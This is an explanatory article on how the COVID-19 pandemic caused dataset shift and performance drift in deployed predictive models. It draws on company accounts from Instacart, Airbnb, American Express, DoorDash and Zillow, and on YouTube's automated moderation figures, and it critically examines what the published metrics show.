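# How the COVID-19 pandemic affected the deployment and reliability of AI systems

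## What changed in 2020 and why it matters to a trained model

Within weeks, the COVID-19 pandemic changed how people shopped, worked, travelled and sought medical care. By early 2020, many companies, hospitals and public bodies already used artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make predictions about these activities, such as which goods would sell out, which card payments were fraudulent and which patients were likely to get worse. Engineers had built these systems on records from earlier years. The systems kept running through the spring of 2020, when the incoming data differed from those records, and some organisations used them for more decisions than before.

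### Learning from past examples

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers. To train it, engineers supply past examples, each with inputs (such as a patient's age, temperature and blood pressure) and a known outcome (such as whether the patient had an infection). A program compares the formula's predictions with the known outcomes and adjusts the numbers until the average error is small. In many systems the numbers then stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

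A model that makes small errors on old examples can be expected to make small errors on new ones only if the new examples come from much the same source, in much the same proportions. If fever usually meant a bacterial infection in the hospital records used for training, the model will give fever a large weight, and that weight will stay the same when the hospital's patients change. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a failure during an earlier pandemic in their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. Google Flu Trends, a product that estimated the spread of influenza in the United States, relied too heavily on simple seasonal patterns and completely missed the H1N1 influenza pandemic.

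### The first months of 2020

The United States detected its first case on 20 January. In March the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and on 13 March the US government declared a national emergency. States then issued stay-at-home orders, and two federal health agencies advised hospitals to put off elective care, as Lange, Ritchey and colleagues (2020) note in *Potential Indirect Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Use of Emergency Departments*.

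Shopping behaviour changed quickly. Phone cases, phone chargers and Lego had been mainstays of Amazon's top ten search terms. Heaven (2020) reports in *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that pandemic goods filled the top ten in several countries in less than a week at the end of February, with Italy first and the United States among the later ones. By the week of 12 to 18 April, every term in the Amazon.com top ten was for pandemic goods, including toilet paper, face masks, Lysol spray and Clorox wipes. The data came from Nozzle, a London consultancy that advises Amazon sellers on advertising.

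A second firm's data show a slower shift in the United States. Shrestha and Thapa Magar (2020), in *COVID-19 marketplace analysis U.S. Amazon search terms*, analyzed more than a million search terms for the retail-data company GrowByData. In January, electronics dominated and only two mask terms made the top ten. Health and sanitation goods held the top three places by the end of February and all ten in March. The two accounts may differ because searches shifted in some countries before others. At the end of February, searches for AirPods and iPhone cases still led to sales more often than searches for the new terms did, so a model that forecast searches and a model that forecast sales would have run into trouble at different times.

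*Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Emergency Department Visits* (Hartnett, Kite-Powell and colleagues, 2020) used US surveillance data to compare four weeks from 29 March 2020 with the same weeks of 2019. Visits fell by 42%, from 2.1 million to 1.2 million a week. The mix of visits also changed. Children aged ten or under went from 12% of visits to 6%, influenza's share fell to about a sixth of its former level, and pneumonia's share nearly doubled. *COVID-19 Pandemic–Associated Changes in Emergency Department Visits* (Adjemian, Hartnett and colleagues, 2021) describes a partial recovery up to July and a new low around the turn of the year, so an engineer who retrained a model on data from one wave could not assume the next few months would resemble it.

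### Three routes from the pandemic to a system

The pandemic could affect an AI system by changing the data it received in use, the records engineers would later use to train or test it, or the tasks people gave it.

Changed incoming data is the most familiar of these. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measures this change in supply-chain records with a statistic that runs from 0, when the old and new values of an input have the same distribution, to 1, when they do not overlap. For predictions about individual order items, six of the seven inputs scored 1, but all six were identifiers (product codes, item numbers and customer accounts). Trading systems gain new codes in ordinary years too, so some of this change may be unrelated to COVID-19.

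Missing or distorted records cause errors later, when they are used to build models. *Delay or Avoidance of Medical Care Because of COVID-19–Related Concerns* (Czeisler, Marynak and colleagues, 2020) estimated from a June 2020 survey that 40.9% of US adults had delayed or avoided care because of the pandemic, and that 31.5% had done so for routine care such as check-ups. A skipped cancer screening leaves no diagnosis in the patient's record, so a model trained on that record may treat someone with undiagnosed cancer as healthy. Forecasts of staffing needs have the same weakness. According to *Post-Pandemic Evaluation of Emergency Medicine Workforce Stability*, one model of the emergency medicine workforce used a baseline that reflected the unusually low visit numbers of 2020, so it probably understated the need for physicians.

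Empty shelves distort sales data in a similar way. A shop with 50 packs of toilet paper records 50 sales whether 50 customers wanted one or 500 did. By mid-March, Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Coronavirus Index*, which tracked the share of pandemic goods among Amazon's best-sellers, had risen to three times its two-year baseline. The firm said the index would have been higher if masks and sanitizers had been in stock. Epidemic forecasts suffered from both changed data and distorted records. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out in *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI* that government measures kept changing how many people fell ill, as well as how many people were tested and who they were.

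Changing a model's role can do harm even when the model performs exactly as before. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts a day for removal and gets 100 of them wrong. If a human reviewer catches 90 of the mistakes, 10 posts are wrongly removed. Without the reviewer, 100 are. Emergency use raises a related problem, because a tool built for one decision may work badly for another. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) separates failures of this sort, in which people used an algorithm wrongly, from failures in which life had changed since it was built, and judges the second kind more common.

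### Names for the changes in the data

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) records how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. Dataset shift is any difference between the P(X,Y) of the training data and the P(X,Y) of the data in use. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the chance of an outcome given the inputs, and P(X|Y) the chance of the inputs given an outcome.

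Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, an online grocer might use a model to predict which customers will order again. If many people over seventy start using the site in April 2020 and reorder at the same rate as earlier customers of that age, the model's predictions for them can still be poor because its training data included few people in that age group.

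Prevalence shift, also called label shift, is a change in P(Y), or how common the outcome is. In its pure form, P(X|Y), or how the inputs are distributed for a given outcome, stays the same. If sports clubs close, for example, a hospital may see fewer broken wrists, but each one still looks the same on an X-ray. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the pure form suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. *Trends in Emergency Department Visits and Hospital Admissions in Health Care Systems* (Jeffery, D'Onofrio and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 24 emergency departments across five states, the share of visits ending in admission rose by between 22% in North Carolina and 149% in New York, relative to the earlier rate. For a model that predicts admission, that is a large prevalence shift. It was probably not pure, since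 the patients who still came were likely to be sicker, but the researchers had no diagnoses to check this against.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), which means that the same inputs now predict a different outcome. A wholesaler's model might have learned that an order of twenty packs of pasta comes from a café, but in March 2020 the same order could come from a family of four. Something similar happened on Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, when shoppers who searched for "face mask" began to want cloth coverings. Staff re-sorted the top 5,000 results by hand, according to Fortune's *How selling 133 million worth of face masks in April helps Etsy* (2020). The standard example in medicine is the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, which the pandemic fundamentally altered at one Michigan hospital, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*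 (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

These categories overlap because a shift in prevalence also changes P(Y|X). By Bayes' rule, the odds of a disease given a symptom equal the odds of the disease beforehand multiplied by a factor for how strongly the symptom points to it. If that factor is 4, a patient with the symptom has a 31% chance of having the disease when 10% of patients have it, but a chance of under 8% when 2% do. It therefore makes sense to keep "concept drift" for changes that remain after a correction for prevalence. Papers also use the terms differently. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020), for example, applies "label shift" to a change in P(Y|X).

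Real shifts usually mix these types. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for splitting a drop in performance by cause. In one of its examples, a model trained in West Virginia to predict employment from census data is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributes part of such a drop to familiar but difficult cases becoming more common, part to a changed relation between inputs and outcome, and part to cases that were rare or absent in training. Reweighting the old data may be enough for familiar cases, while a changed relation may call for new data or new inputs. But the method can compare the old and new relations only for inputs that occur in both datasets, which excludes any 2020 inputs that had no precedent in the older records.

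### Measuring how well a model works

Most of these models produce a score, and the organisation sets a threshold above which the system acts, for example by raising an alert, blocking a payment or hiding a product. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags. The positive predictive value, which is what a nurse answering alerts notices, is the share of flagged cases that are real.

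The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them should turn out to be cases.

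These measures can change independently. In the invented example below, a hospital's model gives each patient a high or low score and raises an alert for every high one. Only the number of infected patients changes.

| | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the infection | 100 | 20 |
| of whom flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without it | 900 | 980 |
| of whom flagged | 90 | 98 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
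| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170 (47%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |

AUROC stays the same because it measures how often a randomly chosen infected patient scores higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one, which doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The infected patient scores higher with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The two tie with probability 0.26, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, does depend on how common infection is, and it falls from nearly one in two to one in seven. Calibration also worsens, so if the software shows "47%" beside every high score, that figure is now more than three times the actual rate. Recalibration, which adjusts the output scores without changing how the model weighs its inputs, can correct the figure.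 But it leaves the patients in the same order, so the alerts are right no more often than before.

Other changes do hurt the ranking. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUROC was 0.91 on data from a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. The second test was an external validation, which uses data from a place or period not used to build the model. They also cite a heart-disease model whose calibration worsened over the years, most likely because more patients took statins. A change in measured accuracy over time, whatever the cause, is called performance drift.

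### Why the evidence can disagree

Evidence about AI systems in the pandemic comes from company statements, platforms' own figures, follow-up of models in use, tests on stored data, reviews of new tools, retraining experiments, official inquiries and surveys. These sources often address different questions. A company can report a broken forecast without giving an error rate. A hospital can find a steady AUROC in the same month that its nurses complain of false alarms, and the table above shows how both can be right. A test on stored records may miss the manual fixes that kept a live system usable, and any gaps that postponed care left in those records carry over into the test. The source's business interests matter too. In May 2020 the consultancy Pactera Edge, which was advising companies with failing systems, told Heaven that "automation is in tailspin". Featurespace, which sells software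 for detecting card fraud, told him that its models had held up fairly well, because people were mostly doing less of what they had done before. Both accounts suited the firms' businesses, though each may be accurate for the systems it covers.

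## Company accounts from shopping, payments, travel and delivery

Few companies published error rates for their models in 2020, but Instacart, a North American grocery service, released some figures. Its customers order online, and workers called shoppers collect the goods from supermarkets. Instacart does not run those supermarkets, so it uses a model to estimate whether a shopper will find a given product in a given store.

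### Instacart's stock predictions

Shoppers mark each item on an order as found or not found, and these marks are the outcomes in the training data. The model gives every product in every store a score between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that a shopper will find it. When the score is low, the app suggests that the customer name a replacement.

From mid-March 2020, customers stockpiled toilet paper, wipes, hand sanitizer, eggs and cheese, and Instacart's predictions became increasingly inaccurate. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that a metric the company used to check the model fell from 93% to 61%. The engineers then cut the training window from several weeks of data to at most ten days, recalculated the scores every hour instead of every three hours, and adjusted the model's hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before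 training. By 9 June, when the article appeared, the metric had risen to about 85%.

Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine-learning director, described the shorter window as a trade-off between the volume of data and its freshness. Suppose shoppers look for one brand of flour in one store five times a day, and that ten days ago the chance of finding it dropped from 90% to 50%. Four weeks of records include 18 days at the old rate and 10 at the new one, so they give a far too high average of about 76%. The last ten days alone average around 50%, but they supply only 50 observations instead of 140. If the rate had been 50% throughout, the typical random error would have been about 7 percentage points with 50 observations and about 4 with 140. A short window therefore helps only when conditions have recently changed. The lost data matters most for products that few people buy. If shoppers look for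 capers once every five days, a ten-day window holds two observations.

Hourly scoring shortens the delay before a model uses new inputs, whereas retraining changes how the model weighs them. If flour sells out at noon and the company doesn't recalculate scores until three, even a well-trained model will keep offering it to customers in the meantime.

Instacart later stopped relying on a single time window. It says its redesigned model combines an item's typical availability over 7 to 180 days, its recent departures from that pattern, and the latest observation from a shopper or retailer. For organic bananas, one store's records from the past week may be enough to estimate typical availability. For a product that hardly anyone buys, the engineers pool sales from stores across the country over 180 days.

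The meaning of the fall to 61% is unclear because Vanian describes the metric in two ways, first as one "used to evaluate how many items are found at a store" and later as one that evaluates the model and is "correct about 85% of the time". The metric could be the share of ordered items that shoppers found. In that case, some of the drop came from empty shelves and would have happened even with a perfect model, as long as customers could still order scarce goods. Or it could be the share of predictions that proved correct, which would be much stronger evidence about the model.

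Instacart can raise the share of items found without improving its predictions, by hiding products whose score is below a threshold. For example, a store might have 800 products that each have a 95% chance of being on the shelf and 200 that each have a 50% chance. If the app shows all 1,000 and orders are spread evenly, shoppers find 86% of what customers order. If the app hides the 200 less certain products, shoppers find 95%, but the app also hides about 100 products that are in the store.

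In *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, the first post in a later series on its blog, Instacart explains why it came to rely on adjusting thresholds. A model needs plenty of observations of the new conditions before retraining can help, and the company found it difficult in a crisis to retrain for several goals at once, including completed orders, advertising revenue and efficient use of shoppers' time. Staff can adjust a threshold without training a new model, and can set thresholds separately for each retailer, place and type of product. Complete orders also mattered commercially, because Instacart's research found that customers who received everything they ordered were twice as likely to come back as those whose orders had a low share of items found.

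Prescott, in *Instacart's Item Availability Architecture*, gives an example in which three models under test, three product categories, four retailers, two regions and eight customer groups would require 576 separate thresholds, one for each combination. His team instead set one base threshold for each model and added or subtracted a fixed amount for each category, retailer, region and customer group. In the example, this takes 20 numbers. During a shortage of baby formula, staff changed only the adjustment for formula.

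Prescott also writes that Instacart restored order quality to pre-COVID levels. His evidence is a chart of the share of orders in which shoppers found every item. The chart is scaled to show the trend and has no usable values. That share is probably not the metric Vanian reported, so the chart doesn't show whether Vanian's metric ever returned to 93%.

Stitch Fix, a clothing company, relied on people while its software caught up. Its algorithms recommend items to human stylists, who decide what to send each customer. Sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose 350% in one quarter, and the stylists had to anticipate tastes that the algorithms had missed, according to Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*. Having stylists already in place probably limited the damage.

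Sellers on Amazon had to cope with changes in customers' behaviour and Amazon's software. Rael Cline, head of the advertising consultancy Nozzle, told Heaven that Amazon normally promotes sellers who use its warehouses, but that in the spring of 2020 its algorithms appeared to favour those who delivered goods themselves. Cline was judging from outside the company, but such a change would have eased the load on the warehouses. The promised delivery time had also become one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked on an advertisement would buy, so Nozzle was discussing with clients how to add it to the software that bids for advertising space.

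### Booking times at an airline and at Airbnb

The clearest technical account from the travel industry concerns an international airline that priced optional extras using a model that estimated how likely a customer was to buy one. Engineers trained the model on data from March to December 2019, and its AUROC fell from about 0.75 in training to about 0.50 in later testing, which is no better than guessing. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, examines what had changed.

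After the pandemic began, customers booked much closer to departure, which shifted one of the model's inputs, the number of days between the booking request and the flight. The researchers used two detection methods to study this input and four others (length of stay, group size, flight duration, and whether the trip was one-way or return).

Fast Generalized Subset Scan looks for changes in the inputs, P(X). It calculates how unusual each new value would have been among the old ones. If nothing has changed, about 5% of the new values should fall in the most extreme 5% of the old distribution. The method searches for groups of bookings and inputs where that share is much higher. It requires no data on who bought what.

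Causal forests look for changes in P(Y|X), the chance of a purchase given the inputs. The researchers treated the pandemic as if it were a medical treatment and estimated, for bookings with the same inputs x,

τ(x) = E[Y | X = x, pandemic] − E[Y | X = x, before]

where Y is 1 if the customer bought the extra and 0 otherwise. A positive value means that customers with those inputs became more likely to buy. But the estimate compares two periods, and the five inputs did not include the price on offer. If the airline changed its prices in 2020, the method could mistake the effect of a new price for a change in customers' willingness to buy.

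Both methods found shifts in all five inputs. Customers more often travelled alone, on one-way tickets and on shorter flights. The dataset records length of stay as zero for a one-way ticket, so a move towards one-way travel changes two inputs at once. The researchers attribute the shorter flights to the airline's decision to operate shorter routes. The five shifts are therefore not independent signs of changed customer behaviour. The airline faced both changed inputs and concept drift.

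Garg and colleagues propose three remedies but left testing them for future work. The shifted records could be reweighted, a separate model could be trained for each pattern, or prices could be set with rules from people who know the business. Timing would also have been a problem in a live system, because causal forests need data from after the change, and the researchers trained theirs on March to August 2020 before testing it on September. They suggest running the subset scan first, since it can raise an alarm without those data. Deepair, a company that employed one of the researchers, funded the academic partners' work.

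Airbnb earns revenue when guests travel, so its forecasters have to predict future trips from bookings. Katz explains in *What COVID did to our forecasting models* that the number of bookings and the gap between booking and travel both swung as regions locked down and reopened, and that models which predicted trips directly could not separate the two changes. The forecasters therefore split the task between two models. One now predicts how many bookings arrive each day, and the other predicts what share of them are for travel in each future period. Multiplying the two predictions gives the number of trips.

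Splitting the forecast revealed a change that was not visible in the booking totals. Total bookings had largely recovered by late 2021, but the share made many months ahead had not. In data from four large US cities, that share was still below its pre-pandemic level at the end of 2022. A forecaster who looked only at the totals might have restored the 2019 assumptions and forecast revenue for the wrong months.

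The forecasters first tried marking the pandemic as a special period in the data. This fitted past bookings well but predicted future ones badly, because each lockdown, reopening and new variant affected bookings differently. They then built a model that estimates the direction and speed of a shift. In a test covering July 2020 to March 2021, they compared how often the outcome fell inside a range that should contain it 80% of the time. It did so 54% of the time with the original model, 71% with the version that marked special periods, and 80% with the new model. Katz gives two different figures for the fall in average error, 31% in the text and 24% beneath the table of results. The test starts in July because the new model needed several months of pandemic data, so it could not have helped in March 2020.

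*How we knew COVID was over*, a later post by Katz, describes the opposite mistake. When the timing of cancellations changed during the worst of the disruption, Airbnb's staff let one of their models adapt to it. Guests then went back to cancelling at their usual times, but the assumption about cancellation timing stayed in the model through several routine updates, and its forecasts kept missing in the same direction until someone looked for the cause.

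### Card fraud

Featurespace reported little trouble with its fraud detection in 2020, even though fraud detection works by spotting unusual purchases and nearly everyone's purchases had become unusual. Its founder, David Excell, told Heaven that purchases which can raise suspicion, such as expensive items and spending in new places, had become rarer. His engineers intervened only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools, which are mid-priced items that a fraud model might flag.

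Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021) describes how American Express took nearly a year to roll out a new version of its fraud model, which should have taken about three months. The model consists of more than 1,000 decision trees, which are short sequences of questions such as whether the customer has visited this shop in the past six months. Together the trees produce a probability of fraud, and the company declines the payment if that probability is above a threshold. In early 2020 staff were preparing the new version, called Gen X, and expected to finish it by March. But shoppers were going from one unfamiliar supermarket to the next in search of supplies, buying online what they used to buy in person, and spending large sums at once, which set off new fraud alerts. While the modelling team reworked Gen X, other staff wrote manual overrides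 for types of payment that the existing model would probably have flagged.

The changed data caused only part of the delay. The team ran its tests on Amazon Web Services, where, according to American Express staff, capacity ran short after lockdowns moved more activity online. Testing a single idea could take up to a month, and staff worked weekends, when servers were easier to get. Amazon would not give Tech Brew its usage figures, so nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of the delay came from shoppers' behaviour and how much from the shortage of servers.

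Gen X went live for 10% of cardholders in mid-November 2020 and reached all 112 million cards in January 2021. The staff judged the launch a success because there was no surge of complaint calls from customers. That is reasonable evidence about wrongly declined cards, which people notice at the till, but weaker evidence about missed fraud.

Two of the company's fraud managers gave a less dramatic account in a 2022 interview, American Banker's *Fraud and Security*. Travel spending on its cards had fallen below zero because refunds exceeded new purchases, and both legitimate spending and fraud had moved online. Nikhil Gupta, one of the managers, said the company had to retrain its models but did not have to change its algorithms overnight. This is compatible with the earlier account. The pandemic caused a long delay in replacing the older model, but that model kept running with manual corrections,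 so the service customers used did not have to change suddenly.

American Express and Featurespace disagree more directly about shoppers. Featurespace's Excell saw people spending less in new places, while American Express saw them shopping at supermarkets they had never visited. The firms may have been looking at different customers or different weeks. Neither published a false positive rate for the period, so outsiders can't tell how often honest customers had their cards refused.

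### Travel times and meal deliveries

Google Maps predicts travel times by combining live traffic with each road's historical pattern, such as its usual speed at eight on a weekday morning. Worldwide traffic fell by up to 50% when lockdowns began in early 2020, so the historical patterns no longer matched actual traffic. Lau (2020) wrote in *Google Maps 101* on 3 September that Google had recently changed its models to favour patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older ones.

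Lau, a product manager at Google, says arrival times have been consistently accurate for over 97% of trips. He doesn't define "accurate" or give a separate figure for the spring. The live data probably reduced the effect of lockdown on predictions for short drives, since the arrival time for a five-minute drive depends little on the previous year's traffic. Predictions for longer trips would have been affected more, because they had to account for traffic that had not yet formed.

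DoorDash, a US meal-delivery company, reached the opposite conclusion about old data. It forecasts orders for each region in half-hour slots to tell drivers where they will be needed. Meals arrive late if a forecast is too low, and drivers wait without earning if it is too high. *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020) reports that the company's model severely underpredicted demand when restrictions began. In earlier years, people had gone out to eat more from March to May, but now they were ordering in. The model then partly recovered before anyone rebuilt it.

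Cai, an engineering intern, and his colleagues expected old records to hurt the model's performance. They tried using fewer records from before the pandemic, and separately fewer from its chaotic first phase. Neither change helped, and some versions did worse. The old model had used eight weeks of data, and extending this to a full year helped a great deal.

A longer history helped DoorDash while Instacart and Google were cutting theirs back, possibly because DoorDash's model takes recent demand as an input, such as the number of orders three days ago. Each forecast therefore starts from current conditions even when the training data are a year old, and the older records help the model estimate how demand changes through a week or around a holiday. Google's system uses the historical pattern as part of the forecast, so an outdated pattern directly affects the result. The companies did not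 vary the amount of history while holding everything else constant, so formal retraining experiments are a better way to settle how much old data to keep.

DoorDash compared its old and new models over the same three weeks. For each day, the team calculated the share of forecasts that were too high, giving more weight to places and times with more orders, and checked whether that share was within a target range. The old model stayed in range 67% of the time and the new one 95%. With one value a day, those percentages correspond to 14 and 20 days out of 21, a difference of six days. The new model also had different settings and better inputs, including the day of the week and the time from the nearest meal, so the improvement can't be attributed to the longer history alone. When Cai wrote, DoorDash was using the new model for half of its forecasts and still checking the effect on the business.

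### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold houses. Its profit depended on predicting what a house would sell for several months later. In its results statement of 2 November 2021, Zillow said it would close the business because house prices were far harder to forecast than it had expected. It also wrote down the value of the houses it owned by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back.

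By this account, the pandemic upset Zillow Offers' forecasts as it had others. US house prices had climbed unusually fast since the summer of 2020, and past sales were a poor guide to when the climb would slow. But two weeks before the closure, Zillow had attributed a pause in its purchases to a shortage of workers and a backlog of renovations. Renovation delays also expose a house's owner to months of further price changes, however good the original forecast was.

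A more basic objection from critics of the business model is that homeowners have information about their houses that a pricing model lacks, such as whether the basement floods, and can turn down low offers. Suppose Zillow bids on 100 houses that are each worth $300,000. Its model is right on average, but it overvalues half of them by $20,000 and undervalues the other half by $20,000. If 40 of the 50 owners with high offers accept, and only 10 of the 50 with low offers do, Zillow has bought 50 houses and overpaid by an average of $12,000 each. At those acceptance rates, buying houses faster would have increased the total loss.

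Opendoor, a rival with a similar business, kept buying houses after Zillow stopped, which suggests that unpredictable prices alone did not make the business impossible. But Opendoor lost more than a billion dollars in 2022, when the US housing market weakened, so its survival is weak evidence that Zillow's forecasters were uniquely at fault. The two explanations also overlap, since the pandemic may have enlarged the errors in a business that already tended to buy the houses it had overvalued. If the errors in the example were $40,000 instead of $20,000, and the same owners accepted, the average overpayment would double. To separate the causes, an analyst would need Zillow's forecasts for the houses it bought and for those whose owners refused its offers, along with the later sale prices of both.

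### How much weight company accounts can bear

Part of the difficulty in comparing these cases is that almost every firm measured something different.

| Account | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Vanian on Instacart | 93%, then 61%, then about 85% | Items found, or possibly correct predictions |
| Garg and colleagues on an airline | About 0.75, then 0.50 | AUROC for purchases of extras |
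| Katz on Airbnb | 54% with the old model, 80% with the new | Outcomes inside a range meant to hold 80% of them |
| Cai on DoorDash | 67% with the old model, 95% with the new | Time that a daily measure stayed in its target range |
| Lau on Google Maps | Over 97% | Trips with "consistently accurate" arrival times |
| Tech Brew on American Express | None for the pandemic period | |

Instacart's 32-point fall and the airline's fall of 0.25 in AUROC can't be compared directly, so they are not evidence that groceries were harder to predict than air travel.

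The recoveries are harder to interpret than the falls. Instacart's engineers changed the model between March and June, but over the same months shops may have restocked and customers may have stopped hoarding. Some of the rise from 61% to 85% might have happened without the changes, since DoorDash's old model improved without a rebuild. The comparisons at DoorDash and Airbnb are more informative because both companies tested old and new models on the same period, though in each case the company's own staff chose the period and the measure.

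Companies also choose which experiences to publish. The first of Instacart's posts and both of Airbnb's advertise job openings, and a post meant partly to recruit is more likely to describe a problem the team solved than one it gave up on. Companies whose models kept working also had little reason to write about it.

Many of the most pessimistic early reports came from firms that sold help with AI systems. Rajeev Sharma of the consultancy Pactera Edge told Heaven about a supplier of sauces in India whose stock system failed when bulk orders arrived, an investment service whose software analyzed the sentiment of news, and a streaming company with faulty recommendations. He gave no error rates and did not name the companies. A year into the pandemic, Dan Simion of the consultancy Capgemini told VentureBeat that clients were still struggling to forecast, and that the question was how quickly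 they could retrain their models. But one of his examples was a maker of industrial parts that had used up its emergency stock and could not move goods across borders, which retraining would not have fixed. Sharma called AI "a living, breathing engine", and four months later a managing director at Accenture, another consultancy, used nearly the same words at the event that Pressman covered. That description encourages clients to buy continuing maintenance. This may be sound advice, but the consultants' anecdotes do little to test it.

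Some retellings made cases look worse or neater than they were. *New behaviors derail old training*, a short item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed Featurespace among the firms "scrambling to retrain" and said it had revamped its models, although Excell had told Heaven the adjustment was minor. New America credited the delayed American Express model with a 30% improvement over older systems, but Tech Brew attributed that figure to the company's first machine-learning fraud model, from 2014.

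The accounts are good evidence that particular systems received data they could not handle, and of how engineers responded. They can't show how common such failures were. That requires a survey, such as the one in which more than a third of banks told the Bank of England that their models had become less accurate.

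## Platform figures on content moderation with fewer human reviewers

The large social-media platforms already published regular counts of removed posts before the pandemic, so outsiders can compare the spring of 2020 with earlier months. The main change at YouTube, Google's video site, was that staff let the software make decisions that people used to make, whereas Instacart's model struggled because shoppers changed their behaviour.

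### How moderation normally worked

YouTube's software flagged videos that might break the rules, and human reviewers decided whether to remove them. Engineers used the reviewers' decisions to train the software. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter.

It makes sense to set a low threshold for software that flags videos for human review. Each false alarm takes a reviewer only a little time, whereas a harmful video that the software misses may stay online. In March 2020, Google acknowledged in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* that it had deliberately configured its systems to pick out content that "may violate" its policies, and that they were not always as accurate as reviewers.

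That month YouTube announced that its systems would start removing some videos without human review, because fewer reviewers could come into the office. Facebook, now called Meta, sent its reviewers home too. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that moderation might be "a little less effective" for a while, and Twitter and YouTube gave similar warnings, as Michigan Public (2020) reported.

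The change also cut the supply of training data. When a reviewer clears a flagged video, engineers gain an example of harmless content that the software found suspicious, which is especially useful for training. If the software removes the video without review, nobody records the mistake unless the uploader appeals and wins. Engineers who treated every such removal as a confirmed violation would train the software to repeat its errors. YouTube said that human review was necessary for training, but did not estimate in its statement how many labels it lost or how much accuracy suffered.

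### YouTube's choice to remove too much

With fewer reviewers, YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some would be harmless. The alternative it described was to remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. YouTube accepted even more errors for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. These removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but that might endanger children.

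To limit the damage to uploaders, YouTube withheld strikes, the formal penalties that count against a channel, for videos removed without human review unless it had very high confidence that they broke the rules. In effect, a strike required more confidence than a removal. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Removed Twice As Many Videos Between April and June* describes two popular channels that received strikes in September 2020. YouTube reversed the strikes and apologised. The article attributes them to the software but offers no evidence that a person wasn't involved.

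The table compares the last quarter before the change took full effect with the first quarter after it. The removal totals come from Tubefilter (2020) and the appeals from MyJoyOnline (2020), which both draw on YouTube's transparency report. The second-quarter reinstatements come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The first-quarter reinstatements were calculated as 25% of that quarter's appeals, based on the success rate YouTube gave.

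| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6.1 million | About 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals rose by 87% on these figures, but YouTube said they had more than doubled. TheWrap gives a lower first-quarter total of 5.6 million, which would fit YouTube's statement and would still put reinstated videos at 0.7% of removals. The first quarter was also a low starting point. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports 8,988,500 removals in the second quarter of 2019, so the increase over a year was only 27%.

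Software was the first to detect 95% of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020. That percentage doesn't measure how many videos YouTube removed without human review.

### Estimating errors from appeals

Neither 1.4% nor 50% is the software's error rate. The 1.4% includes only mistakes that uploaders appealed successfully, and uploaders did not appeal 97% of removals. If one in ten people whose videos YouTube wrongly removed had appealed, and all of them had won, there would have been about 1.6 million wrong removals, or 14% of the total. If half had appealed, the share would be 2.8%.

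The 50% figure covers only videos whose owners appealed. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, so mistakes are probably overrepresented among these videos. Even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, their decisions show only that about 161,000 removals were wrong and about 164,000 were right. The other roughly 11 million removals were not examined, so the overall error rate could be anywhere between 1.4% and 98.6%.

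YouTube said that "millions" of flagged videos were cleared. If that means at least two million a quarter, and YouTube normally removed about six million, at least a quarter of the flags were false alarms. Removing every flagged video would have produced errors at that rate. YouTube may have acted only on the stronger flags, so this rough calculation doesn't estimate the error rate for the spring of 2020, but a true rate near 1.4% would be surprising.

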